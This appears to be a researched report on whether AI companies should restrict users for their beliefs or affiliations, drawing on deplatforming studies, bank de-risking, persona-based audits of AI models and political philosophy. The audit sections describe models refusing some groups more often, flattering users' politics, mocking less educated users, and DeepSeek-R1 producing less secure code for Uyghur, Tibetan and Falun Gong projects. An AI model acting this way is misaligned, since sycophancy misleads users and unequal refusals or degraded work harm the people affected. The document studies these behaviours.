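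Both communities shrank. The_Donald lost about 14,400 posts a day, 55 percent of its earlier average, and Incels lost about 2,650, or 73 percent. Both also attracted fewer newcomers. But The_Donald became nastier. Among posts that mentioned its usual targets, such as Democrats and leftists, the share that software rated as toxic rose by 42 percent. Incels showed no significant change.

Those who moved posted more on average than members had on Reddit. The ban may have inflamed them, or the keenest members may have been the ones who moved. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested this by matching people who kept the same username and comparing their activity before and after the move. These people had been unusually active on Reddit and mostly posted less after moving. Among The_Donald's matched users, activity fell to about a quarter of its previous level in the busiest quarter and roughly doubled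 in the quietest quarter. Some of that contrast would appear without any ban, since people chosen for an unusually busy period tend to be less busy in the next one. The overall fall among matched users is better evidence that the ban didn't inflame them.

Counting posts can also miss people who only read. After the Capitol attack, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the American right, and the site went offline. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* measured browsing as well as posting. Parler's users spent more time on other fringe sites, and their total activity on such sites did not fall significantly. In *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media*, Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023) found that people who joined Gettr, another conservative network, after Twitter banned them were more likely to stay there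 than Gettr users who kept a Twitter account.

The forum Kiwi Farms lost about half its activity and traffic after Cloudflare and other companies cut it off. Some 87 percent of its casual users left, but only half of its core members did, according to research reposted by HackerNoon. The forum is still running. Yen (2025), in *Cutting a Hydra's Head*, notes that during a major Cloudflare outage in November 2025, people struggled to reach ChatGPT while Kiwi Farms stayed online.

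These cases may differ partly because of the alternatives available to the people who left. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) makes this point about Voat, a site that took in users Reddit had banned. Voat was tiny in 2015, but by 2018, when Reddit banned forums about the QAnon conspiracy theory, Voat had many more users and several QAnon communities. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) cautions that heavier traffic on Voat after a ban does not prove that particular people moved there.

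People displaced by a ban do not always move somewhere worse. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) examined a Reddit forum for people trying to leave anti-feminist communities. After Reddit banned Braincels, a successor to Incels, 46 more of its users than expected posted in the recovery forum, an increase of 95 percent. After Reddit banned another anti-feminist community, the increase was 21 users. These numbers are tiny compared with the thousands of people who used the banned forums.

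### Why banks drop whole groups

Banks are a closer comparison in one respect, because a bank account, like a chatbot, is mostly a private tool for ordinary life. The law requires banks to know who their customers are and to report suspicious transactions, and this has led them to drop whole groups of honest people to avoid risk instead of managing it. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, calls this de-risking.

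A bank can shut out a group without any hostility towards it. A bank that misses a terrorist financier may pay an enormous fine, but it pays little or nothing for turning away an honest charity. Checking a charity that sends money to Syria also takes staff time, and a small account may not earn enough to cover it. In its 2023 strategy on de-risking, the US Treasury named profitability as the main reason for the practice.

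In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion over failures to stop money laundering. Two years later it told several Muslim organisations in Britain, including the Finsbury Park Mosque and the charity Ummah Welfare Trust, that it was closing their accounts because they fell outside its "risk appetite". It made no specific accusation against them. In the United States, the Charity & Security Network reported in 2017 that two-thirds of American nonprofits working abroad had trouble with banks, most often delayed transfers.

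Sanctions have a similar effect on individuals. American law restricts dealings with people who live in Iran, but most Iranians living in the United States are allowed to have a bank account. TCF, a Minnesota bank, still closed the accounts of a group of Iranian students around the end of 2012. This protected the bank from a small risk of breaking the law, but the students had to find another bank.

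### Accounts closed over politics

The dispute over politically motivated account closures, often called debanking, has drawn more attention. In Britain it centres on Nigel Farage, the politician who campaigned to leave the European Union. Coutts, a private bank, decided to close his accounts. In July 2023 he obtained the bank's internal file on him, which recorded that his views were "at odds with our position as an inclusive organisation". The file also recorded a commercial reason, that he was about to pay off a mortgage and would no longer meet the bank's financial threshold.

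Lawyers hired by NatWest, which owns Coutts, later concluded that the closure was lawful and made mainly for commercial reasons, though the bank had treated Farage badly. Without the file, he would have had little to contradict a purely commercial explanation. Britain's financial regulator then asked more than 30 firms about closures over the previous year and, based on their answers, found none made mainly for political reasons. For new contracts from 28 April 2026, British providers must usually give 90 days' notice and a specific reason for closing an account, which should make such claims easier to test.

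In the United States the complaints come mostly from conservatives, gun businesses and cryptocurrency companies. Reuters searched the federal database of consumer complaints in 2025 and found that few complaints about closed accounts mentioned politics or religion. This is weak evidence that closures for those reasons are rare, because customers who never learn why their account was closed can't complain about the reason.

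On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*. It told regulators to stop treating damage to a bank's reputation as a risk in their supervision, because officials could use reputational risk to push banks into dropping unpopular customers. It also told them to look for banks that had restricted customers over their politics, religion or lawful business, and to penalise those banks where appropriate. The order required the Small Business Administration to tell its lenders to find customers they had wrongly dropped and offer to reinstate them.

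The first findings came in December 2025 from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. It reported that between 2020 and 2023 the nine largest national banks had policies that restricted or required extra review of certain lawful industries, including oil, coal, firearms, tobacco, adult entertainment and cryptocurrency. These findings support the complaint that big banks disfavoured some businesses for reasons other than financial risk. They don't show that banks closed ordinary people's accounts for voting Republican, and the agency was still reviewing such complaints. Trump sued JPMorgan Chase in January 2026, alleging that it had closed his accounts for political reasons. The bank denies closing accounts over politics.

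The order does much less for a Muslim charity. It can stop an official from objecting to an unpopular customer, but banks can still be fined for missing a terrorist financier, and those fines make the charity expensive to serve.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

A social network, a bank and a chatbot provide different things, so losing one differs from losing another.

| | Social media ban | Bank account closure | Chatbot ban |
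|---|---|---|---|
| What the person loses | An audience and contact with a group | Payments, savings and often the ability to get paid | Private help with work, study and daily life |
| What the company can see | Public posts and some private messages | Transactions, but rarely what the money is finally for | The request itself, and often the reason for it |
| The usual substitute | A smaller site with fewer readers | Another bank, or cash | Another chatbot, or a downloaded model |

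The good results of social media bans mostly don't carry over to AI bans. Removing a hate group's leaders from Facebook worked because their followers stopped seeing their posts. If an AI company bans the same leaders, they lose only some help with writing, and their followers can still read their posts. An AI ban is more like a social media ban when a customer uses a model to run thousands of fake accounts, because the ban then reduces what the public sees. But that customer's conduct already justifies the ban, whatever group they belong to.

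Displacement is probably a bigger problem for AI than for social media. The_Donald shrank when it moved because a forum is less useful without its members, but a chatbot works just as well for someone who switches alone. The best downloadable models are only months behind the leading closed ones, so a banned user can find something nearly as good, as QAnon's followers could on Voat in 2018. The company that banned the user also stops seeing their requests, including any that would have shown they were planning an attack.

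AI companies could make almost the same mistakes by association as Airbnb, because they can also see shared payment cards, addresses and company accounts. Someone who pays for a subscription with a relative's card could end up in Amanda's position. The safest use of such links is the example Airbnb gave, catching a banned person who comes back under another name.

Appeals would probably be weak too. Amanda and Southern's parents got a second look after journalists or angry supporters became involved, and in another case Vice found that Airbnb reopened a rejected appeal after a reporter called. Most people can't get a reporter to take up their case. Banks have a further reason not to explain their decisions, because American law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them as suspicious. An AI company that had passed a user's name to the police might want to keep quiet for the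 same reason, but it would not have that excuse for leaving an ordinary ban unexplained.

Cloudflare's experience with authoritarian governments suggests that banning one group can set a precedent for banning others. If an AI company banned members of one hateful movement, a government could ask it to ban members of an opposition party and quote the company's own reasons for the first ban. The company could still refuse, but it could no longer say that it never judges customers by their affiliations.

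The incentives that led banks to de-risk could also affect AI companies. A company may face a lawsuit and bad publicity if a user commits an attack after talking to its chatbot, but few people will hear about an Iranian student it turned away. The cheapest way for the company to reduce its own risk would be to exclude groups that look risky and bring in little money.

AI companies have less excuse than banks for judging customers by who they are. A bank that sends a charity's money to Syria often can't tell whether the money will buy food or weapons, so it judges the sender and the recipient. An AI company can read what the charity is asking for. If the charity wants help with a grant application for a clinic, the company can provide it without judging the charity's members.

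## Do AI models already treat users differently by ideology or background?

Researchers have found many AI models that treat users differently based on their beliefs or background, which can happen even when the company has no rule about users' beliefs. The most common effect is political sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answers towards the user's apparent politics. Some models also refuse requests from certain kinds of people more often, and a few have given certain people worse answers. The size of these effects, and sometimes their direction, varies between models.

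### How a persona test works

In a persona test, researchers send a model the same request many times and change only what the supposed user says about themselves. One version might open with "I'm a lifelong conservative" and another with "I'm a lifelong liberal". Any consistent difference between the replies must come from what the user said about themselves.

The basic measure is the refusal rate for one group minus the refusal rate for the other. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 requests when they come from conservatives and 20 when the same requests come from liberals. The gap is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 1.5. Reporting both helps, since a model that refuses 3 percent of one group's requests and 1 percent of the other's has a ratio of 3 but a gap of only 2 points.

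Models answer partly at random, so a gap can also arise by chance. The standard error is the usual measure of how large such chance gaps tend to be. In this example it is √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 100), or about 6 points. Chance can easily produce a gap of up to twice the standard error, so a 10-point gap is weak evidence that the model treats the two groups differently. With 1,000 requests from each group, the standard error falls to about 2 points, and chance would almost never produce a 10-point gap.

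An average can hide a large difference. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), Li, Chen and Saphra sent political requests, some for right-leaning arguments and some for left-leaning ones, to GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT.

| Type of request | Refusals to conservatives | Refusals to liberals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | 44% | 76% | −32 points |
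| Left-leaning | 68% | 40% | +28 points |
| Average of the two | 56% | 58% | −2 points |

GPT-3.5 often refused to write arguments that the user seemed likely to dislike, though its treatment of the two groups looks almost equal if you read only the last row.

The invented users may not resemble real ones. Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot with a five-sentence biography, and Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write the biographies itself. The women in them said things like "as a woman", while the men never mentioned being men. The researchers also threw out some sets of biographies, including one in which White users declared pride in their "White American heritage". This kind of test is good for finding which stereotypes a model has learned, but it is a poor guide to how often the model refuses real conservatives or immigrants.

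### What researchers found in 2024

Li and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests. Some were political, and others asked for information that chatbots often withhold, such as how people cheat in tests. On the latter, a user's stated politics made no significant difference to the refusal rate, but GPT-3.5 refused younger people, women and Asian-Americans more often. Refusal rates on these requests also sometimes differed significantly between two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group, so some of the demographic gaps may come from the particular biographies.

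GPT-3.5 also seemed to infer users' politics from nonpolitical facts. The researchers compared how often it refused each request from a given persona with how often it refused the same request from declared conservatives and declared liberals. It treated Black, female and younger users more like liberals. It treated fans of the Dallas Cowboys, an American football team with a conservative fanbase, much like conservatives. Across the league, the more conservative a team's real fans were, the more GPT-3.5 tended to treat users who claimed to support that team like conservatives, with a moderate correlation of 0.42.

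In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) measured how accurately models answered users with different backgrounds. They added short user biographies to 1,817 multiple-choice questions on school science and common misconceptions, then gave them to GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B. On the misconception questions, all three models were less accurate for users described as having little education and for those described as non-native English speakers. Accuracy fell most for users with both traits.

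Claude Opus refused to answer those people almost 11 percent of the time, against 3.61 percent when the question came with no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused them no more often than anyone else. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 43.74 percent of Claude's refusals to less educated users. Claude declined one technical question as "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", though it gave other users the correct answer. It also avoided subjects such as nuclear power, female health and the 9/11 attacks with less educated users from Iran or Russia.

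Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies they generated were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results. For a separate comparison of highly educated users from the United States, Iran and China, they adapted real biographies of PhD students. With these, GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no difference between countries, though Claude still did worse for Iranians. Companies have since replaced all of these models, so the figures are out of date. The experiments still matter because they showed that a biography irrelevant to a question could change whether a model answered and whether it was right.

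### Which users do current models refuse?

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) includes the largest recent test of refusals, which used 2,700 invented profiles that combined different ideologies, races, genders, ages and levels of education. Models were given a profile and then a question from a national election survey, such as one on abortion or immigration, to answer on a five-point scale. The full study covered ten models, but two produced too few usable results in this part. It also included some older models for comparison.

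Most of the open-weight models refused less than 1 percent of the time, which left no room for a political gap. These are the results for the models with the clearest differences, and for one without:

| Model | Refusals to conservatives | Refusals to liberals | Refusals to neutral profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.6% | 21.2% | 33.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.5% | 3.1% | 7.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.5% | 16.2% | 11.9% |
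| GPT-6 Luna | 2.4% overall, with no gap of 5 points or more | | |

Llama 3.1 8B refused conservative profiles about 1.6 times as often as liberal ones. The researchers left this small, older model out of their main analysis, and it would be wrong to generalize its result to AI models as a whole.

The last column helps to explain the gaps. Llama 3.1 8B refused neutral profiles almost as often as conservative ones, so its gap came mainly from refusing liberals less often. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused neutral profiles least, so stating any ideology made a refusal more likely, and stating a conservative ideology had the largest effect. Refusal rates also varied by race, but the pattern differed between models. Llama 3.1 8B refused Indigenous profiles most, at 43 percent, while Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 5.5 refused White profiles most.

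These models declined to rate a political statement, which harms a user much less than declining to help with a tax form would. Models are also probably most cautious about political ratings, so the gap might shrink or vanish on everyday tasks, which this experiment did not cover.

Stated race also affected refusals in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), which tested a model by having it continue sentences such as "Collectivist anarchism could also be seen as". The model completed 706 of these openings for some stated identities but not for others. Random refusals would also produce mixed results, but across the 4,248 replies to these openings, refusal rates for users who said they were Black and users who said they were White differed by far more than chance could explain.

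Some evidence also suggests that researchers have overestimated the effect of personas. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues tested 16 open-weight models with 15 personas based on gender, race, religion and disability. The choice of model explained most of the variation in refusals, followed by the task and then the persona. When asked to judge whether a text was offensive, Llama 2 13B refused 87.36 percent of the time, while Qwen2.5 32B never refused. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused far less than older ones, but Google's Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma.

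The prompts in that experiment, however, asked how someone else, such as "a Muslim person", would label a text. A model might refuse because it will not guess what Muslims think. The experiment is a good reason not to blame every refusal on identity, but it provides little evidence about how models treat Muslim users.

### Six AI systems in conversation

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested six systems with 7,500 scripted conversations, which are closer to ordinary use than a single question with a biography attached. The simulated user chatted for seven turns, revealing a view on the topic along the way, then asked a direct question, such as "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for an answer. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a control with nothing at stake, pineapple on pizza. Each combination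 of system, topic and type of user was tested in 50 conversations.

Timoneda counted a reply as a refusal whenever the system gave no view of its own, even if it explained both sides at length. This definition is much broader than usual. A user who gets a careful summary of the abortion debate hasn't lost access to anything, so a refusal rate of 92 percent here doesn't indicate the loss of access that it would for requests to fix code. The definition is still useful for showing which users a system gives its opinion to.

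| System | Abortion | Catalan independence | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Refused only 7%; liberal answers to liberals, middling ones to strong conservatives | Answered most users and moved towards their views | Scientific consensus for everyone |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Answered strong conservatives 35% of the time and hardly anyone else | Refused 96%, whoever asked | Consensus for everyone |
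| Grok 4.3 | Refused 85%; middling answers to liberals, strongly anti-abortion ones to conservatives | Leaned against independence with every kind of user | Played down the problem, most of all to sceptics |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Refused 76%; the rest moved sharply with the user | Answered and agreed with most users | Consensus for everyone |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Refused 78%; the rest were liberal, more so for liberals | Refused most users, and moved with them when it answered | Consensus for everyone |
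| Gemma 4 31B | Refused everyone | Refused almost everyone | Consensus, but refused sceptics nearly half the time |

All six systems condemned Nazism as firmly to a user who had expressed sympathy for the Nazi period as to a neutral one, even when pressed. This is reassuring, though the script covered only one type of sympathetic user and one well-known subject.

On abortion, Claude's overall average looked perfectly balanced, but it took a position in 48 of its 139 usable replies to strong conservatives (35 percent) and in only about 3 percent of its replies to everyone else. Some of those 48 replies were liberal and some conservative, so they were not simply flattery. It is hard to say whether they left the conservatives better or worse off.

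In the survey experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused conservatives more often than liberals. In the chat experiment, Claude Opus 4.8, made by the same company, refused strong conservatives less often. Either the different models or the different formats could explain the reversal. In any case, a result for one model doesn't establish how its developer's other products behave.

Timoneda used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, two of the systems being tested, to judge the replies. The two models agreed with each other 93.9 percent of the time, and the main results held when either judged alone. A human who checked 700 of the classifications agreed with them fairly well. Small samples are a bigger weakness, because systems that usually refuse leave few opinions to study. Mistral's pattern on abortion is based on 135 replies and Grok's on 122.

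### Agreeing more

When models did respond, their answers mostly shifted towards the user's views. In the survey experiment, stated ideology had a larger effect than race, gender, age or education in all eight models with enough usable answers. On a five-point scale, the gap between a model's answers to liberals and to conservatives ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B.

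A user's wording can change a model's answer even if the user doesn't declare their politics. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also asked matched pairs of questions that differed in vocabulary, such as "undocumented migrants" in one and "illegal immigrants" in the other. The seven open-weight models switched to the opposite side of the issue in 16.9 percent of pairs, and the three closed ones in 4.2 percent.

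A model can respond to what users say they think or to the group they say they belong to. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models to separate these effects. Each model commented on a short news item about a policy. Some prompts gave the user a label, such as "Committed Conservatives", and described that group. Others gave the user's personal opinion without a label, and others included both. Other AI models then scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

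All 13 models responded differently based on the user's political label alone, so they assumed opinions the user had never expressed. The models that responded most to labels generally responded least to stated opinions, with a correlation of −0.76 between the two rankings. Kimi K2.5's comments differed by 15.8 points between right-wing and left-wing labels but leaned slightly against users who gave only an opinion. Llama 3.3 70B's comments differed by 4.6 points for labels and 10.3 for opinions. A company that tested only with stated opinions would conclude that Kimi resists political flattery.

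When a user's label conflicted with the view they argued for, models sometimes responded to the label. If a user labelled as a committed conservative argued for a left-leaning policy, Kimi K2.5 moved 6.9 points to the right. Such users have said what they think but get a reply based on their label, which is a mild form of judging people by their group.

Labels also produced fewer obvious signs of bias than opinions. The AI judges found that models presented one side as the only defensible one in 18 percent of ordinary comments, 30 percent of those with a label and 38 percent of those with an opinion. Fu and colleagues conclude that users would find a label's effect harder to notice. This is plausible, but the prompts told the models to give an opinion and not to mention the user's identity, which itself made the label's influence less visible. The AI judges' scores matched human ratings only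 moderately in a check of 100 replies.

Timoneda's conversations suggest that a model's agreement with a user can build up before anyone asks it a direct question. DeepSeek and Mistral first replied to four statements of the user's own view on abortion, and each reply leaned further towards the user than the last. On a scale from 0 (abortion should always be illegal) to 10 (it should always be legal), DeepSeek's fourth reply averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals. Both models then refused about three-quarters of the direct questions, so a test that recorded only those refusals would have missed the earlier agreement.

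Agreeing with users does more damage on questions of fact than on matters of taste. Every system in that experiment moved towards the user's taste in pizza, which misleads nobody about the world. On climate change, Grok 4.3 gave answers close to the scientific consensus to users who had revealed nothing about themselves, averaging 9.64 out of 10. With strong sceptics it averaged 6.78, and in about a quarter of its answers to sceptics it said the warming was mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. Grok was also the only system that applied its guess about the user to a new subject, giving answers on gun control that followed the user's position on abortion.

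### Answering worse

Someone who is refused knows it and can try another model, but someone who gets a worse answer may never find out. The best-known evidence that a model gives some users worse answers comes from tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied a line about who the code was for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". It tried 121 combinations of customer and place with each task and sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another AI model rated the security of the code. Compared with a human reviewer on a sample of 85 answers, it identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy.

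According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), 19 percent of DeepSeek-R1's code had serious flaws when the prompt didn't mention a customer. Lawfare gives 16 percent as the comparable figure for a Western open model, so the security of DeepSeek-R1's code was ordinary by default. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 percent. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, though it is actually 43 percent. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also made the code significantly less secure.

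An earlier round of CrowdStrike's tests, reported by the *Washington Post* in September 2025, had a different baseline. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong Tibet and Taiwan queries* puts it at about 23 percent, rising to more than 42 percent for projects linked to Islamic State. DeepSeek also refused 61 percent of Islamic State requests and 45 percent of Falun Gong requests, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek research suggests*. Helen Toner of Georgetown University said that people had worried about such behaviour "largely without evidence".

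The evidence on refusals is stronger than the evidence on code quality. Western models almost always wrote the code for Falun Gong, so a refusal rate of 45 percent is far too high to be chance. The Islamic State figure is less revealing about Chinese politics, because many developers outside China would also want their models to refuse a terrorist group. CrowdStrike tested code quality with only 250 prompts for each combination, and the most extreme result among 121 combinations will usually overstate the problem.

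CrowdStrike also asked DeepSeek-R1 to build a whole website for a Uyghur community group. The site worked and had a sign-up form and an administrators' page, but anyone on the internet could open that page and read the members' data. The flaws appeared every time CrowdStrike repeated the test. When it asked for a football fan club's site instead, the flaws were much less severe. A leaked membership list is especially dangerous for a group that a government is watching.

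One of CrowdStrike's explanations is that DeepSeek may have trained its model to comply with Chinese rules requiring AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The model could then have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad and behaved badly when they appeared, even in a programming task. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* reports two other possibilities, deliberate sabotage and poorer training data from some regions.

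Poor regional data might explain the results for Tibet, but not those for Falun Gong, which is a spiritual movement rather than a place. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. A smaller model, built on Llama and trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, often showed even stronger biases. A learned association explains this better than a filter does, because a filter around the original model would not have carried over to the smaller one.

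CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in these results because it sells security products, and its report ends with an invitation to try them. It didn't name the two Western models it used for comparison, so that part is hard to check. But it published its prompt pattern and the list of customers and places, apart from some company names, and anyone can download DeepSeek-R1, so another laboratory could repeat the central test. DeepSeek has since replaced the model that CrowdStrike tested.

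### Which effects do companies intend?

A model's reluctance to take sides is the clearest case of design. Developers write rules about political questions and train their models to follow them. Timoneda sees proof of this in the pizza test, arguing that since every system adapted to the user's taste in pizza, each could also have adapted on abortion, and those that held back must have been restrained. The test shows that the systems can adapt, but not quite that somebody chose each pattern, because a model trained to be careful about politics in general could easily become more careful with some users than with others by accident.

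Sycophancy is mostly a by-product of training, which rewards a model for answers that reviewers prefer, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that the same process is partly why models gave less educated users worse answers. A reviewer who doesn't know a subject may reward an answer that confirms a misconception, and the model may learn to give such people answers like that. The researchers also suspect that the training text contained prejudice against non-native speakers, but they did not test either explanation.

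Other cases seem partly intended and partly accidental. DeepSeek-R1's refusals to help Falun Gong may come from training that DeepSeek intended, while the insecure code was probably an accident. Grok's conservative lean matches the stated aims of its developer, then called xAI, which presented it as an alternative to chatbots it considered too "woke". But those aims didn't require Grok to tell climate sceptics what they want to hear. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they want their models to be politically neutral. According to Timoneda, neither company's published guidance as of July 2026 explained how a model should treat a user whose politics it has guessed.

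### What outsiders cannot tell

Users and researchers often cannot tell whether a refusal came from an AI model itself or from another part of the system, such as a filter. DeepSeek-R1 was an exception because anyone can download it and read its reasoning. CrowdStrike found that the model described Falun Gong as "a sensitive group" in its reasoning, planned the requested code in detail, and then declined to help. There was no filter around the model, so it must have learned the refusal in training. With a closed model, only the company that runs it can check this.

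Moderation can also depend on how a person reaches a model. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, typed 100 sensitive questions and statements into the Gemini and ChatGPT websites and sent the same text through the companies' APIs. An AI judge classified 18 percent of replies on both websites as restricted or softened, against 9 percent through Gemini's API and 13 percent through OpenAI's. A separate classifier put the rates at 82 percent on the web and 58 percent through the APIs. These results differ too much for the exact rates to be reliable, but both methods showed more moderation on the websites, a difference neither company disclosed.

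Researchers usually run persona tests through an API, as Timoneda did with GPT, Claude and Grok, so their results may not hold for people who use the ordinary apps. Those people might get more refusals, and nobody knows whether the extra refusals are spread evenly across different kinds of user.

The company that hosts a model can also affect its answers. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1 with mostly Western models on 100 questions about subjects that are sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed clearly from the other models', but Amazon's hosted copy of the same model gave answers much like theirs. On sensitive American subjects, neither version stood out. Readers of a claim about how "DeepSeek" behaves therefore need to know whose copy the researchers used.

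Behaviour can also change between versions of a model. Timoneda compared saved conversations with Grok 3 from February 2026 with conversations with Grok 4.3 in July. When they took a position on abortion, Grok 3 agreed with both liberals and conservatives, while Grok 4.3 agreed only with conservatives. An ordinary bias score would have shown almost no change, because the average, with refusals counted as neutral, moved only from 5.10 to 4.72 out of 10. Grok 3 is no longer available to test, so the comparison was possible only because Timoneda had kept the transcripts. Even with them, outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended the change.

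Individual users are the least able to detect unequal treatment. A liberal who gets a balanced summary from Claude can't see that a conservative got an opinion, and a Uyghur group whose website leaks data can't see that a football club received safer code. Only the companies have enough real conversations to measure how often this happens outside experiments. But to compare users by politics, a company would have to work out what each user believes, and many users would object to that more than to an occasional refusal.

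## Is a person's belief or affiliation a fair ground for restriction?

Much of the unequal treatment researchers have found in AI models is probably accidental, but a company that deliberately restricted people for their beliefs or memberships would need a moral justification, even where the law allows it. Some beliefs and memberships do make violence more likely, which is the usual justification, but so few believers become violent that banning them all would fall almost entirely on harmless people. Active membership of a violent group is a better ground, largely because it is something a person does.

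### The case for exclusion

Someone who thinks bombing civilians is justified is more likely to do it than someone who finds the idea repellent. An AI company that restricts access on this basis is generalising, as insurers do when they charge young drivers more. In his 2003 book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that a statistically sound generalisation can be fair even when it is wrong about many individuals. American rules at the time, for example, made airline pilots retire at 60, although many older pilots could still fly safely. Testing each pilot would also involve generalising, because a medical test relies on what happened to other people with similar results.

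A provider may also refuse to help a cause because it finds the cause abhorrent, regardless of the risk of harm. This is a good reason to refuse to write a racist party's posters, and perhaps to refuse the party as a customer, but a poor reason to refuse to help a party member understand a letter from the hospital. That help may free up time for the member to spend on the cause, but so may many ordinary services, such as dental care, and we don't consider the people who provide them complicit.

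Finally, a tolerant society may defend itself. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls asked whether tolerant people may suppress a sect that would deny freedom to others. He thought the sect would have no right to complain, but that this alone did not entitle anyone to suppress it. In his view, others may restrict its freedom only when they "sincerely and with reason believe" that their own security and free institutions are in danger. He also hoped that intolerant people living under free institutions would come to value them. McKinnon (2013) goes further in *Vertical Toleration as a Liberal Ideal*, arguing that a liberal state must tolerate certain types of citizen even when they threaten its stability.

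Rawls's test requires evidence of danger, not just intolerance. A movement arming itself to seize parliament would meet it, but a man who tells a chatbot he would abolish elections and then asks how to make compost would not. Rawls was also writing about a whole society's institutions, whereas a company applying his test would decide by itself when democracy was in danger.

### The case against

Banning people from AI because of a belief penalizes everyone who holds it for what a few might do. It also treats an opinion as if it were already an act. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people should be free to publish the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but may be punished for shouting it to an angry mob outside a dealer's house. Someone with a violent opinion can still lose interest, change their mind or decide never to act on it. Asking an AI for help with an attack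 is much closer to shouting to the mob than to publishing an opinion.

People with the power to exclude others will misjudge whom to exclude. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this concern to early liberal thinkers, who wanted to limit the power of governments and churches because people are fallible. John Locke observed in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) that every church considers itself orthodox, so a power to suppress false religion will somewhere be used against the true one.

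Yet Locke would not tolerate atheists, because he thought that promises and oaths could not bind them. He also excluded people whose religion put them in the service of a foreign ruler, which many readers have taken to mean Catholics. In both cases he predicted danger from people's beliefs or affiliations, and hardly anyone would defend these exceptions now. He made this mistake in a book about tolerance, and a company's trust and safety team can make it too.

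Political hostility makes such mistakes more likely. Simpson's *Should Political Discrimination be Unlawful?* cites experiments in which people favoured their own party's supporters when awarding scholarships, hiring and even allocating COVID-19 vaccines. In American data from 2012–13, discrimination by party was at least as strong as discrimination by race. Staff who had to list unacceptable beliefs would probably share some of these biases.

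Simpson's main argument is about democracy. He imagines Simona, who works in finance and wants higher taxes on the rich. She is allowed to join the party that agrees with her, but her colleagues despise it and she might lose a promotion. He compares this to a road toll. Someone with only £10 may be able to pay the toll or buy supper, but not both. Simona likewise has to choose between her politics and her career, which makes her less free even though neither is forbidden. Simpson concludes that the law should protect people's political beliefs at work and when they buy goods and services.

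If a company bans users for their party membership, someone who depends on its AI model for work might avoid joining a party for fear of losing access. This fear could keep many more people out of politics than the company ever bans. Mill similarly worried that private threats to people's livelihoods could silence them as effectively as prison.

Simpson accepts that the law need not protect fascists. He suggests that legislators could let the government ban particular movements, as many countries do with terrorist groups, or could write principles for courts to apply. Either way, a public body would decide, and people could challenge the decision. He would still protect many movements that stand in the way of justice, because their members have as much right as anyone else to help shape their society.

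### How much does a belief add to the evidence?

The argument about risk depends on numbers that no company has published, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a service has 10 million users, of whom 100 are planning violence. Of these 10 million users, 100,000 hold an extremist belief, including 50 of the plotters. Suppose half of all plotters ask for something plainly dangerous, such as how to build a bomb for a crowded station, and one in 100,000 other users does so out of curiosity or bravado.

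| Users the company singles out | Plotters | Harmless users | Chance that one of them is a plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Those with the belief | 50 | 99,950 | 0.05% |
| Those who make the request | 50 | About 100 | About 33% |
| Those with the belief who make the request | 25 | About 1 | About 96% |

The last row assumes that plotters with the belief are as likely as other plotters to make the request, so 25 of the 50 do. About one of the 99,950 harmless believers also makes it, at a rate of one in 100,000. The chance that a believer who makes the request is a plotter is therefore 25 out of 26, or 96 percent.

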